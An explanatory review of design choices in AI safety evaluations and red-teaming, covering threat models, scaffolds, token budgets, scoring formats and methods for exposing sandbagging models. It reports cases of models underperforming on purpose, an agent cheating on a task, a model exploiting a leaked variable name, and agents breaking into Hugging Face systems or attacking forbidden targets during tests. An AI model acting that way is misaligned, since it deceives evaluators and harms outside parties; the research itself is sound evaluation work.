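# Empirical support for design choices in AI safety evaluation and red-teaming

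## What choices go into a safety test, and what counts as evidence for one?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of an AI system in an area where harm could result. It may measure what the system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and private firms run others. The results inform the developer's decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Red-teaming is a related method in which people attack or provoke a system, either themselves or using software, to find harmful behaviour. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, traces the term through computer security to military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy.

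*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes between terms that testers use loosely. It defines a benchmark as a single measuring tool, such as a fixed set of questions, and an evaluation as the whole protocol, which starts from something that could go wrong and works back to a way of testing for it. It also separates capability, which is what a model can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do by default. A model might write malicious code well when asked but never write it otherwise, so a test of capability gives little evidence about propensity, and vice versa.

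Anyone who builds a safety test makes dozens of decisions. Those that may change the result are design choices. A single test from the spring of 2026 includes most of the important ones.

### One test, from its purpose to the release decision

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well it could attack computer networks. AISI tracks such skills so that governments can prepare for them. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the hardest part of the test was a pair of simulated networks. Taking over one of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from a first look round to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its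 10 attempts.

AISI first needed a *threat model*, a statement of who might do harm, to what, and by which means. It assumed an attacker who already has access to the network and tells the model to attack. CSET regards the threat model as the choice that shapes all the others, and uses the example of a bank to explain why. A bank that fears burglars should give its red team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the vault, it should provide personnel files instead, because lockpicks would only make that person look suspicious.

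Another choice is the test's *format*. AISI also gave Mythos Preview "capture-the-flag" challenges, separate puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and it solved 73% of those at expert level. AISI built the simulated networks because each puzzle tests only one skill, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

*Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, extra training, computing budget and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of steps. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its 22 steps are its result for that budget, and AISI expects it would do better with a larger one.

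*Scoring* in this test depends on what is counted, even though each step is either complete or not. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, looks like a fairly close second by average steps, with 16 to the leader's 22, but it completed no takeovers. When the output is text that may or may not be harmful, a person or another model has to judge it. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those 18 offered an AI judge, and the reviewer found nothing in any of the documentation about how reliable the judges' scores were.

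Ten attempts make a small *sample*. By the standard exact method, three successes in ten are compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and on those two figures alone one could not be confident that the newer version was better. (It also finished the second network, which the first version never did, so there is other reason to think so.)

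*Coverage* is the share of relevant harms, attacks or settings that a test exercises. Two simulated networks cover very few of the settings that exist. The second, "Cooling Tower", imitates an organisation with industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI learned almost nothing about attacks on industrial equipment.

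The test was not fully realistic because the networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has let it in. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

In this test the model does the attacking. When testers attack the model instead, they also have to choose the *attackers*, who may be specialists, members of the public or other AI models. Another choice is *who tests*. AISI is a public body outside the company. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, the developer OpenAI ran its own tests and also worked with a testing firm, Irregular. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

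The last choice is the *threshold*, the level of capability or risk at which someone must act. AISI set none for its network. Anthropic cited the large increase in Mythos Preview's capabilities when it decided not to make the model generally available and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. That reason is much less precise than a limit on the number of takeovers.

OpenAI started from a written threshold when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training,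 so it built a replacement from 20 more recent flaws. Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and released it with its most advanced cyber functions initially limited to a small group of testers. Even with a written threshold, people had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system, together with the benchmark results, was enough to meet it.

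### How much exercises differ

Different testers make these choices differently. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) gave an early systematic account of these differences in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined six red-teaming exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and classified 104 research papers.

The exercises differed in purpose, from finding national security risks to finding anything "harmful", and in threat model, when the organisers had specified one. Some used handpicked experts as testers, others used crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, and others used language models. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while in two of the exercises red-teaming reportedly went on for six or seven months before release. In half of the cases, the organisers published no examples of the harmful behaviour they had found,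 while in one case they released a full set of 38,961 attacks. The papers also varied in method. In 20 of them people probed models by hand, in 42 people had help from AI, and the rest relied on automated search or on attacks against a particular weak point.

Feffer and colleagues worked from public reports, and companies disclose only part of what they do, so the six cases are not a representative sample of industry practice. They do show that readers can learn very little about an exercise from the word "red-teaming" alone. In response, Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, on matters such as the model version, the team's make-up, the instructions and the computing budget.

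Organizations with different purposes, such as a bank and a hospital, need different tests. But when two teams with the same purpose test the same model in different ways and reach different findings, an outsider cannot tell whether to believe the first team, the second or neither. A clean result is also hard to interpret. Feffer and colleagues observed that crowdworkers short of time kept to the areas where harmful output came easily, so a lack of findings in a harder area may mean only that nobody tried for long. Choosing between two designs requires a reason to think that one is better, and a survey of what people do cannot provide it. There was no consensus to rely on either. At a workshop that CSET held in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices.

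### Kinds of support

Reasons for a design choice vary in strength, and the weakest is usually *argument* alone. For example, OpenAI tests whether its models can troubleshoot laboratory work because it hypothesizes, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If the hypothesis is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing, even if OpenAI runs them carefully.

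*Practitioners' experience* adds evidence from real cases. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI gave the model, Astra, five candidate proteins without revealing how many would bind to a target. Staff who read the transcripts noticed that some interim versions of Astra had worked out the number because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". This example is a good reason to read transcripts, but it doesn't show how many such leaks a reader would miss.

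*Expert agreement* combines many people's experience. Schuett and colleagues, whose survey Feffer and colleagues cite, found that 98% of respondents wanted leading AI companies to commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. This near-unanimous result shows only what the respondents believe, and they may all have drawn on the same few cases.

An *observational comparison* compares tests that happened to differ. The contrast between hurried crowdworkers and patient experts is one example. But the experts also had more computing power and sometimes had access to versions of the model without its protections, so we can't tell from these cases whether expertise caused the difference in results.

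The remedy is a *controlled comparison*, in which researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) launched 22,500 automated attacks and varied only the instructions behind them. They then repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as attacker and target. This form of *replication* guards against a result that holds for only one set of models, though replication by a different team would guard against more kinds of error.

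The hardest evidence to get is a *check against a known truth or a later outcome*. Researchers can create the known truth themselves, as in research Grey and Segerie point to, where models underperformed selectively on tests for dangerous capabilities because the researchers had made them do so. The researchers then know what the model can do and can see whether a given elicitation method recovers it. Checks against real outcomes are rarer. OpenAI built one test after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test tempts a model to do something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. So the test picks up a kind of behaviour that has occurred in the world. But OpenAI wrote it after the incident, and it may still miss future ones.

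This order is a rough guide. A sound argument can be worth more than a poor experiment, and some claims hardly need an experiment, such as the claim that a network is easier to attack without defenders than with them. It is still useful to know which grade of support each choice has, and an evidence map (a table of interventions against outcomes that marks where studies exist) is one way to record it.

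### A different result or a truer one

A well-run experiment can show that a design choice affects the result without showing which option to use. Evidence that changing the scaffold changes the score, for example, is *sensitivity evidence*. Choosing between scaffolds requires *accuracy evidence*, which shows that one setting brings the result closer to a known truth or a real outcome.

Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of tasks with one scaffold and 60% with another. If the question is what the model can do at most, the target is its highest success rate across all the set-ups available to a capable user. Leaving chance aside, neither result can exceed that maximum, so 60% must be closer to it. In this case, evidence that the result is sensitive to the scaffold is also evidence about which scaffold gives the more accurate estimate.

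The logic holds only if the successes are valid. If the better scaffold also let the model read the answers to half of the tasks, it might have earned only 25 points of the 60% without them, and the lower score would be the better guide. Grey and Segerie mention a real run in which an agent cheated on a research task, and nobody could tell from that run whether it had the skill being tested. If testers try fifty scaffolds on a handful of tasks and report the best score, luck will also have inflated it, so they should confirm it on fresh tasks.

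Neither score alone shows how the model usually performs. That is an average of *p*(*s*), weighted by how often people use each set-up. If nine in ten users have the weaker scaffold, the average is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%. If nine in ten have the stronger one, it is 57%, and if most people use a third scaffold, it could fall outside the 30–60% range. The weights have to come from data on real use, because further work on the two scaffolds can't supply them. If "usually" refers to propensity, meaning whether the model does harmful things that nobody asked for, then success on assigned tasks is the wrong thing to measure.

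In the Astra system card, the choice of how to score refusals decided which side of a threshold the model fell on. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) and refused 16. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. Astra would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It got 38 of the other 44 right, and at that rate it would have answered about 14 of the 16 correctly, though the refused questions may well have been harder. The true score probably lies between 63.33% and 90.00%, and OpenAI had good reason to use the higher figure because it wanted a cautious estimate. Testing a version of the model without refusal training would narrow the range, and OpenAI does use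 such a version in its tests for the Critical level in biology.

Sometimes testers choose a setting they know is inaccurate. To measure how fast cyber skills are growing, AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that budget, and the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed. But without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle, so it keeps the cap to have a working measure that allows comparison between models. The capped figure for GPT-5.5 is therefore not the most that an attacker could get out of it. If an uncapped score for one model were compared with a capped score for its predecessor, part of the difference would come from the larger token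 budget rather than from progress.

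## How much do elicitation methods change measured capability?

Elicitation settings other than a token cap can also lower a model's score. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

That claim appears to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review of published techniques. To compare methods tested on different benchmarks, the review converted each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* uses a technique to reach a score that would require compute *C′* without it, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of *C′*/*C*. Toolformer, for example, is a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It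 beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and many were worth more than 20 times. Most of these numbers are lower limits. One combination of cleaner training data and majority voting was worth more than 2,000 times the compute on two mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, though, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took their numbers from other papers, typically the ones that introduced each technique, and inventors have little reason to choose benchmarks on which their technique fails. The numbers are also old. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than nine times the compute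 on many benchmarks, but developers now train models to do that anyway. The review is good evidence that elicitation can matter a lot, but testers today can't use it to work out how much to add to a score.

### Prompts

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Worked examples can improve results a great deal, and details that shouldn't matter can also affect them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger, et al., 2024) cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

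A prompt's effect varies from model to model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of testers examined five models, two of which were *sandbagging*, or performing below their real ability on some tests. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen other standing instructions, including Bible verses and orders to do badly. Some apparently irrelevant prompts raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, and different models responded to different prompts. There were too many combinations of prompt, model and task to run each one often enough to rule out chance. A prompt that elicits one model's best performance may therefore do little for its successor, and testers who use the same prompt for every model may unknowingly favour some of them.

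### Tools and scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested scaffolds more systematically, running five models through three scaffolds with preregistered predictions and a preregistered analysis plan. GAIA consists of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

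The baseline scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The "planner-actor-rater" scaffold divides the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress and can trigger a revision. In the "planner-then-executor" scaffold, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with planner-actor-rater. This gap of 28 percentage points was the largest for any single model. For the other models on those questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 points (GPT-5.5) to 26 (Claude Haiku 4.5).

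Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The prediction holds for Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. It fails on the harder questions, where the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so testers can't assume that the scaffold will stop mattering as models improve.

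The 28-point figure is uncertain because it depends on how unfinished runs are counted. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete. The main cause was a software fault that affected only Anthropic's models and stopped many of Opus's runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace gets 28 points by leaving out the affected runs, which in effect assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when a model fetched a web page, so it may have been more common on hard questions, in which case the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

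The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct, including the 28-point gap, therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two elaborate scaffolds had identical tools and gave Opus about the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools might explain most of Opus's gap.

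Haiku's results on the easier questions are better evidence about structure alone. It answered 23% correctly when it had to plan first, clearly worse than with planner-actor-rater and the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the opposite result on the harder questions, scoring 86% when it planned first and 75% with planner-actor-rater, though the margins of error overlap. So structure can matter, but the best structure for one model may be the worst for another.

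METR, a research organisation, looked for an effect of scaffolds on AI agents' *time horizon* and didn't find one. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Many people suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action.

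METR used a bootstrap to check how much of any difference chance could explain, drawing many random samples from the results and repeating the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex may perform worse, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Several differences between the studies could reconcile this with Starace's result. METR compared scaffolds that people had already worked on, whereas Starace's ReAct was an unmodified baseline. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its own two default scaffolds. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help most when the model isn't already planning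 by itself.

The tasks also differed. METR's agents work alone, whereas Claude Code and Codex are built for a user who checks in. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR tested only two pairs, using software connections it called rough, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Most plausibly, a poor scaffold can lower a score by tens of points, while an elaborate one adds little to a competent one. Consistent with this, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), cited by Starace, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot. Scaffold choice matters less if testers only want to rank models, because Ndzomga (2026), also cited by Starace, compared 33 scaffolds and found that scores shifted but the ranking stayed stable. On safety benchmarks, as opposed to capability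 tests, scaffold effects appear to be small once the question format is fixed.

### Token budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at high budgets, while older ones gained less.

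Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would require raising the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt.

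AISI warned that hacking might be a special case and that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, covered seven benchmarks. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five of them with one simple scaffold, and results for the other two, both on hacking, came from earlier data. The table gives results for the five, averaged over the six models. The fourth column shows the gain from raising the usual budget to the highest one tested. The last column shows the gain from dividing that highest budget among ten separate attempts and counting a success if any attempt succeeds.

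| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from ten attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
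| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The small gains have different causes. Testers already run the two software benchmarks with large budgets, so increasing them further added little. HealthBench is usually run with a tiny budget, yet making it 600 times larger improved scores very little, perhaps because the model has no way to check its advice. The large gains also differ in how well they are supported. The FrontierMath gain is 11.7 ± 11.0 points and is based on only 12 problems.

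On AISI's 71 separate hacking puzzles, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the token budget changes a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The token cap that testers choose therefore affects both the level of capability and the rate of progress they measure.

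Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the measured time horizon. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that tokens grow in proportion to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between about 1.6 and 2 times the tokens. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to take over "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated network that a person would need 20 hours to take over.

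METR, by contrast, found that the preliminary time horizon for Opus 4.5 barely changed when it raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million. It had raised the budget because it worried that Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the result is consistent with the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro. But it came from one model in one scaffold, so it doesn't show that 8 million tokens is enough for software tasks in general.

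Scores can also fall when models get more reasoning tokens or time. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that two mid-sized open models did best on competition mathematics with 12,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse beyond that. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave models between 4 and 20 minutes for data-analysis problems, and scores fell at least once with more time in 17 of 40 combinations of model and problem. Each setting had five runs, so much of that may be noise.

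The curves in McFadyen and colleagues' study can't fall, because a run counts as a success once the model submits a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. Their main figures therefore apply to a user who can recognise the right answer when it appears.

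### One long attempt or several short ones

The same issue arises when testers let a model try several times. If a model solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 10% and ten attempts, that is 65%. A hacker can benefit from this because it is obvious when a break-in has worked, but a novice who receives ten laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. For the novice, the useful figure is the success rate of the protocol they would pick, which depends on how they choose.

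Feedback makes a similar difference within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they weren't. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

Ten attempts use ten times the budget of one, so a fair comparison holds the total budget fixed, as in the last column of the table. Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only has to write an answer. On the other three, each attempt needs a long run of work to make progress, and ten attempts overtook one only close to the highest budget. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. If testers always split their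 budget, they may underestimate new models in particular.

### Choosing a budget

Since the success rate can keep rising with the budget, testers need a rule for when to stop. Irregular proposed using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests calculating it at several budget caps and finding the cap where it is lowest. The numbers below are invented except for the $10, which is roughly what AISI's runs cost on average with a cap of 50 million tokens.

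| Cap (tokens) | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1 | 2% | $50 |
| 20 million | $4 | 16% | $25 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |

With a low cap, most of the money goes to attempts that stop too early. Raising the cap from 5 million to 20 million costs $3 more per attempt and adds 14 points of success, or about $21 for each extra success. That is less than the $50 average at the 5 million cap, so the average falls. Raising the cap again to 50 million costs another $6 per attempt and adds 9 points, or about $67 for each extra success. That is more than the $25 average at 20 million, so the average rises. The average cost per success is lowest at the cap where an extra success costs the same as the average. Above that cap, a growing share of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

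AISI presents this as a way to find out most of what a model can do without overspending. The rule is useful for predicting the behavior of a cost-conscious attacker with many possible targets, who should give up at 20 million tokens and try another target. But it is a poor way to find the most a model can do. In the example, a tester stopping there would report 16% and miss the 25% reached with a longer run. An attacker who wants one particular target may need the longer run, because some tasks are never solved by short runs, however often they are repeated.

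For a ceiling, testers have to keep going until the curve flattens, and then they need a definition of "flat". McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of the budget and convert it into points per tenfold increase:

*g* = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if *g* is below 1. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means a gain of less than 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling. On a benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each, that is one and a half successful runs out of 500. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success is enough for a curve to count as still rising. They offer the rule only as a description, and it would need many more runs to reliably show that a budget was large enough. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", based on whether the hardest task a model can solve has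 stopped getting harder.

At $10 per run, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles would cost only about $3,600 per model. Much longer tasks would cost far more, and nobody has yet shown that cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that the gain from each tenfold increase eventually shrank. A straight-line extrapolation from the smaller budgets would therefore overestimate performance at the largest ones, which is one reason to doubt that cheap runs are a reliable guide.

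### Recovering an ability that testers know is there

When better elicitation raises a model's score, researchers can't tell from the new score how much ability the evaluation still misses. To measure that, they need a model whose real ability they already know.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They could measure a model's full ability by including the password. They then tried to recover that ability without it, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a chosen set of examples.

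On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked others as well. Bad demonstrations never recovered the full ability, however many were used. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own real level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by an earlier Claude.

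Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, often worked too, but it failed when the model almost never produced a correct answer to begin with. This is a problem for safety testing because there may be nobody to write good demonstrations if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any human expert.

Hofstätter and colleagues continued this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that only fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability to write code. The method introduced in *Reference-Grafting*, which intervenes in a model's internal workings, matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models. The paper still ranks fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes the model itself. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head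 functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

Taylor and colleagues made the test harder by running it as a contest. One team prepared the five models and tried to fool the other, which didn't know which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. They judged one of the five correctly. They said they were confident that only one of the models was safe to release, but that model was one of the two that were sandbagging.

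In the second phase, the team could train the models and judged two of the five correctly, but training worked better than that score suggests. Training on one correct demonstration of the task in question restored both sandbagging models to full performance, though the team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result later. Demonstrations from a different task helped only with the model that underperformed across the board. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the missing performance and lowered most scores, although it had worked in earlier studies, which often used training material much closer to the test.

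This is the best evidence that an elicitation method gives a truer result, but fine-tuning can also overshoot. One sandbagging model was underperforming by 13 points on a set of hacking puzzles, and fine-tuning on a single demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes gained 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, several models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. The testers also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest test score, so the results partly reflect luck. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a fair estimate of what an attacker could get by fine-tuning the model, but it may overstate what the model could already do.

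It is also unclear how far these findings apply to models that develop underperformance on their own, because researchers trained it into the models in these studies, which may make it easier to remove. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models with the lock built in from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The study by Taylor and colleagues was also small, with ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of testers. Neither study varied the scaffold or the token budget, so there is no comparable check on how much capability those methods miss.

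### How much effort is enough

Real attackers may put in much more effort than testers do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that if Google DeepMind's own staff can't get a model to help with something harmful, that suggests outsiders can't either. To account for the extra effort a bad actor might make, Google DeepMind gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections or a weakened version of them. This is sensible, but nobody has measured how large an advantage is needed to make up for a given difference in effort. Shah and colleagues say red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

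In practice, testers stop when their time runs out or when they judge that they have done enough. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR treats its results as reasonable lower bounds. Its routine checks include reading transcripts where one scaffold did much worse than another. In the comparison with Claude Code and Codex, this showed that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. Such checks improve a test, but testers can't tell from finding one fault how many remain.

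AISI's protocol is a checklist, and AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The science is standard experimental practice, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot, keeping training material separate from test material and reporting methods that failed. The craft is writing good prompts, building scaffolds, spotting gross failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats some of these items as evolving norms among its staff. It also recommends matching the effort to the attacker, since attackers differ in skill, expertise and computing power.

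AISI's account of the protocol doesn't compare teams that used the checklist with teams that didn't. Such a trial could be run on models whose hidden ability the organisers know. The nearest thing to it is Taylor and colleagues' contest, where the choice of method mattered more than the hours spent. After 160 person-hours of testing without training the models, the testers had cleared a sandbagging model for release, but training it on one demonstration was enough to expose it.

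## How much do question format and scoring change the result?

Elicitation affects what a model produces, but the score also depends on how testers word the question and mark the answer. Either choice can make the same model look several points safer or more dangerous.

### Multiple choice or free text

Most popular safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which software can mark, but users mostly ask open questions and read prose answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on the same 220 questions in both formats. Software extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice answers, and another model judged the open-ended ones. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

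| Benchmark | What a good answer does | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | resists agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | is correct | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | is correct | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

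Models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on the three safety benchmarks when the questions were open-ended rather than multiple choice, but 9 points lower on general knowledge, so no single correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The format can also change the ranking. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% on open-ended questions.

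One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question includes the flattering answer, whereas in free text the model has to come up with an answer itself. But the format and the marking method changed together, so a lenient judge could produce the same pattern. A second model rechecked 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, though Gringras acknowledges that blind re-marking by people would be a stronger check. The samples were also small, with 70 questions on sycophancy and 30 from TruthfulQA. This is evidence only that scores are sensitive to the combined change in format and marking. For a chatbot, though, the open-ended score is closer to real use if the judge is reliable.

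### A scaffold that removes the options

The format experiment grew out of a larger, preregistered study of scaffolds. Gringras tested six models on the three safety benchmarks above and on a fourth, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look harmful. The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses.

Answers were safe 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Both differences fall within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. With the third scaffold, "map-reduce", the rate was 68.6%, which is 7.3 points lower than without a scaffold (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

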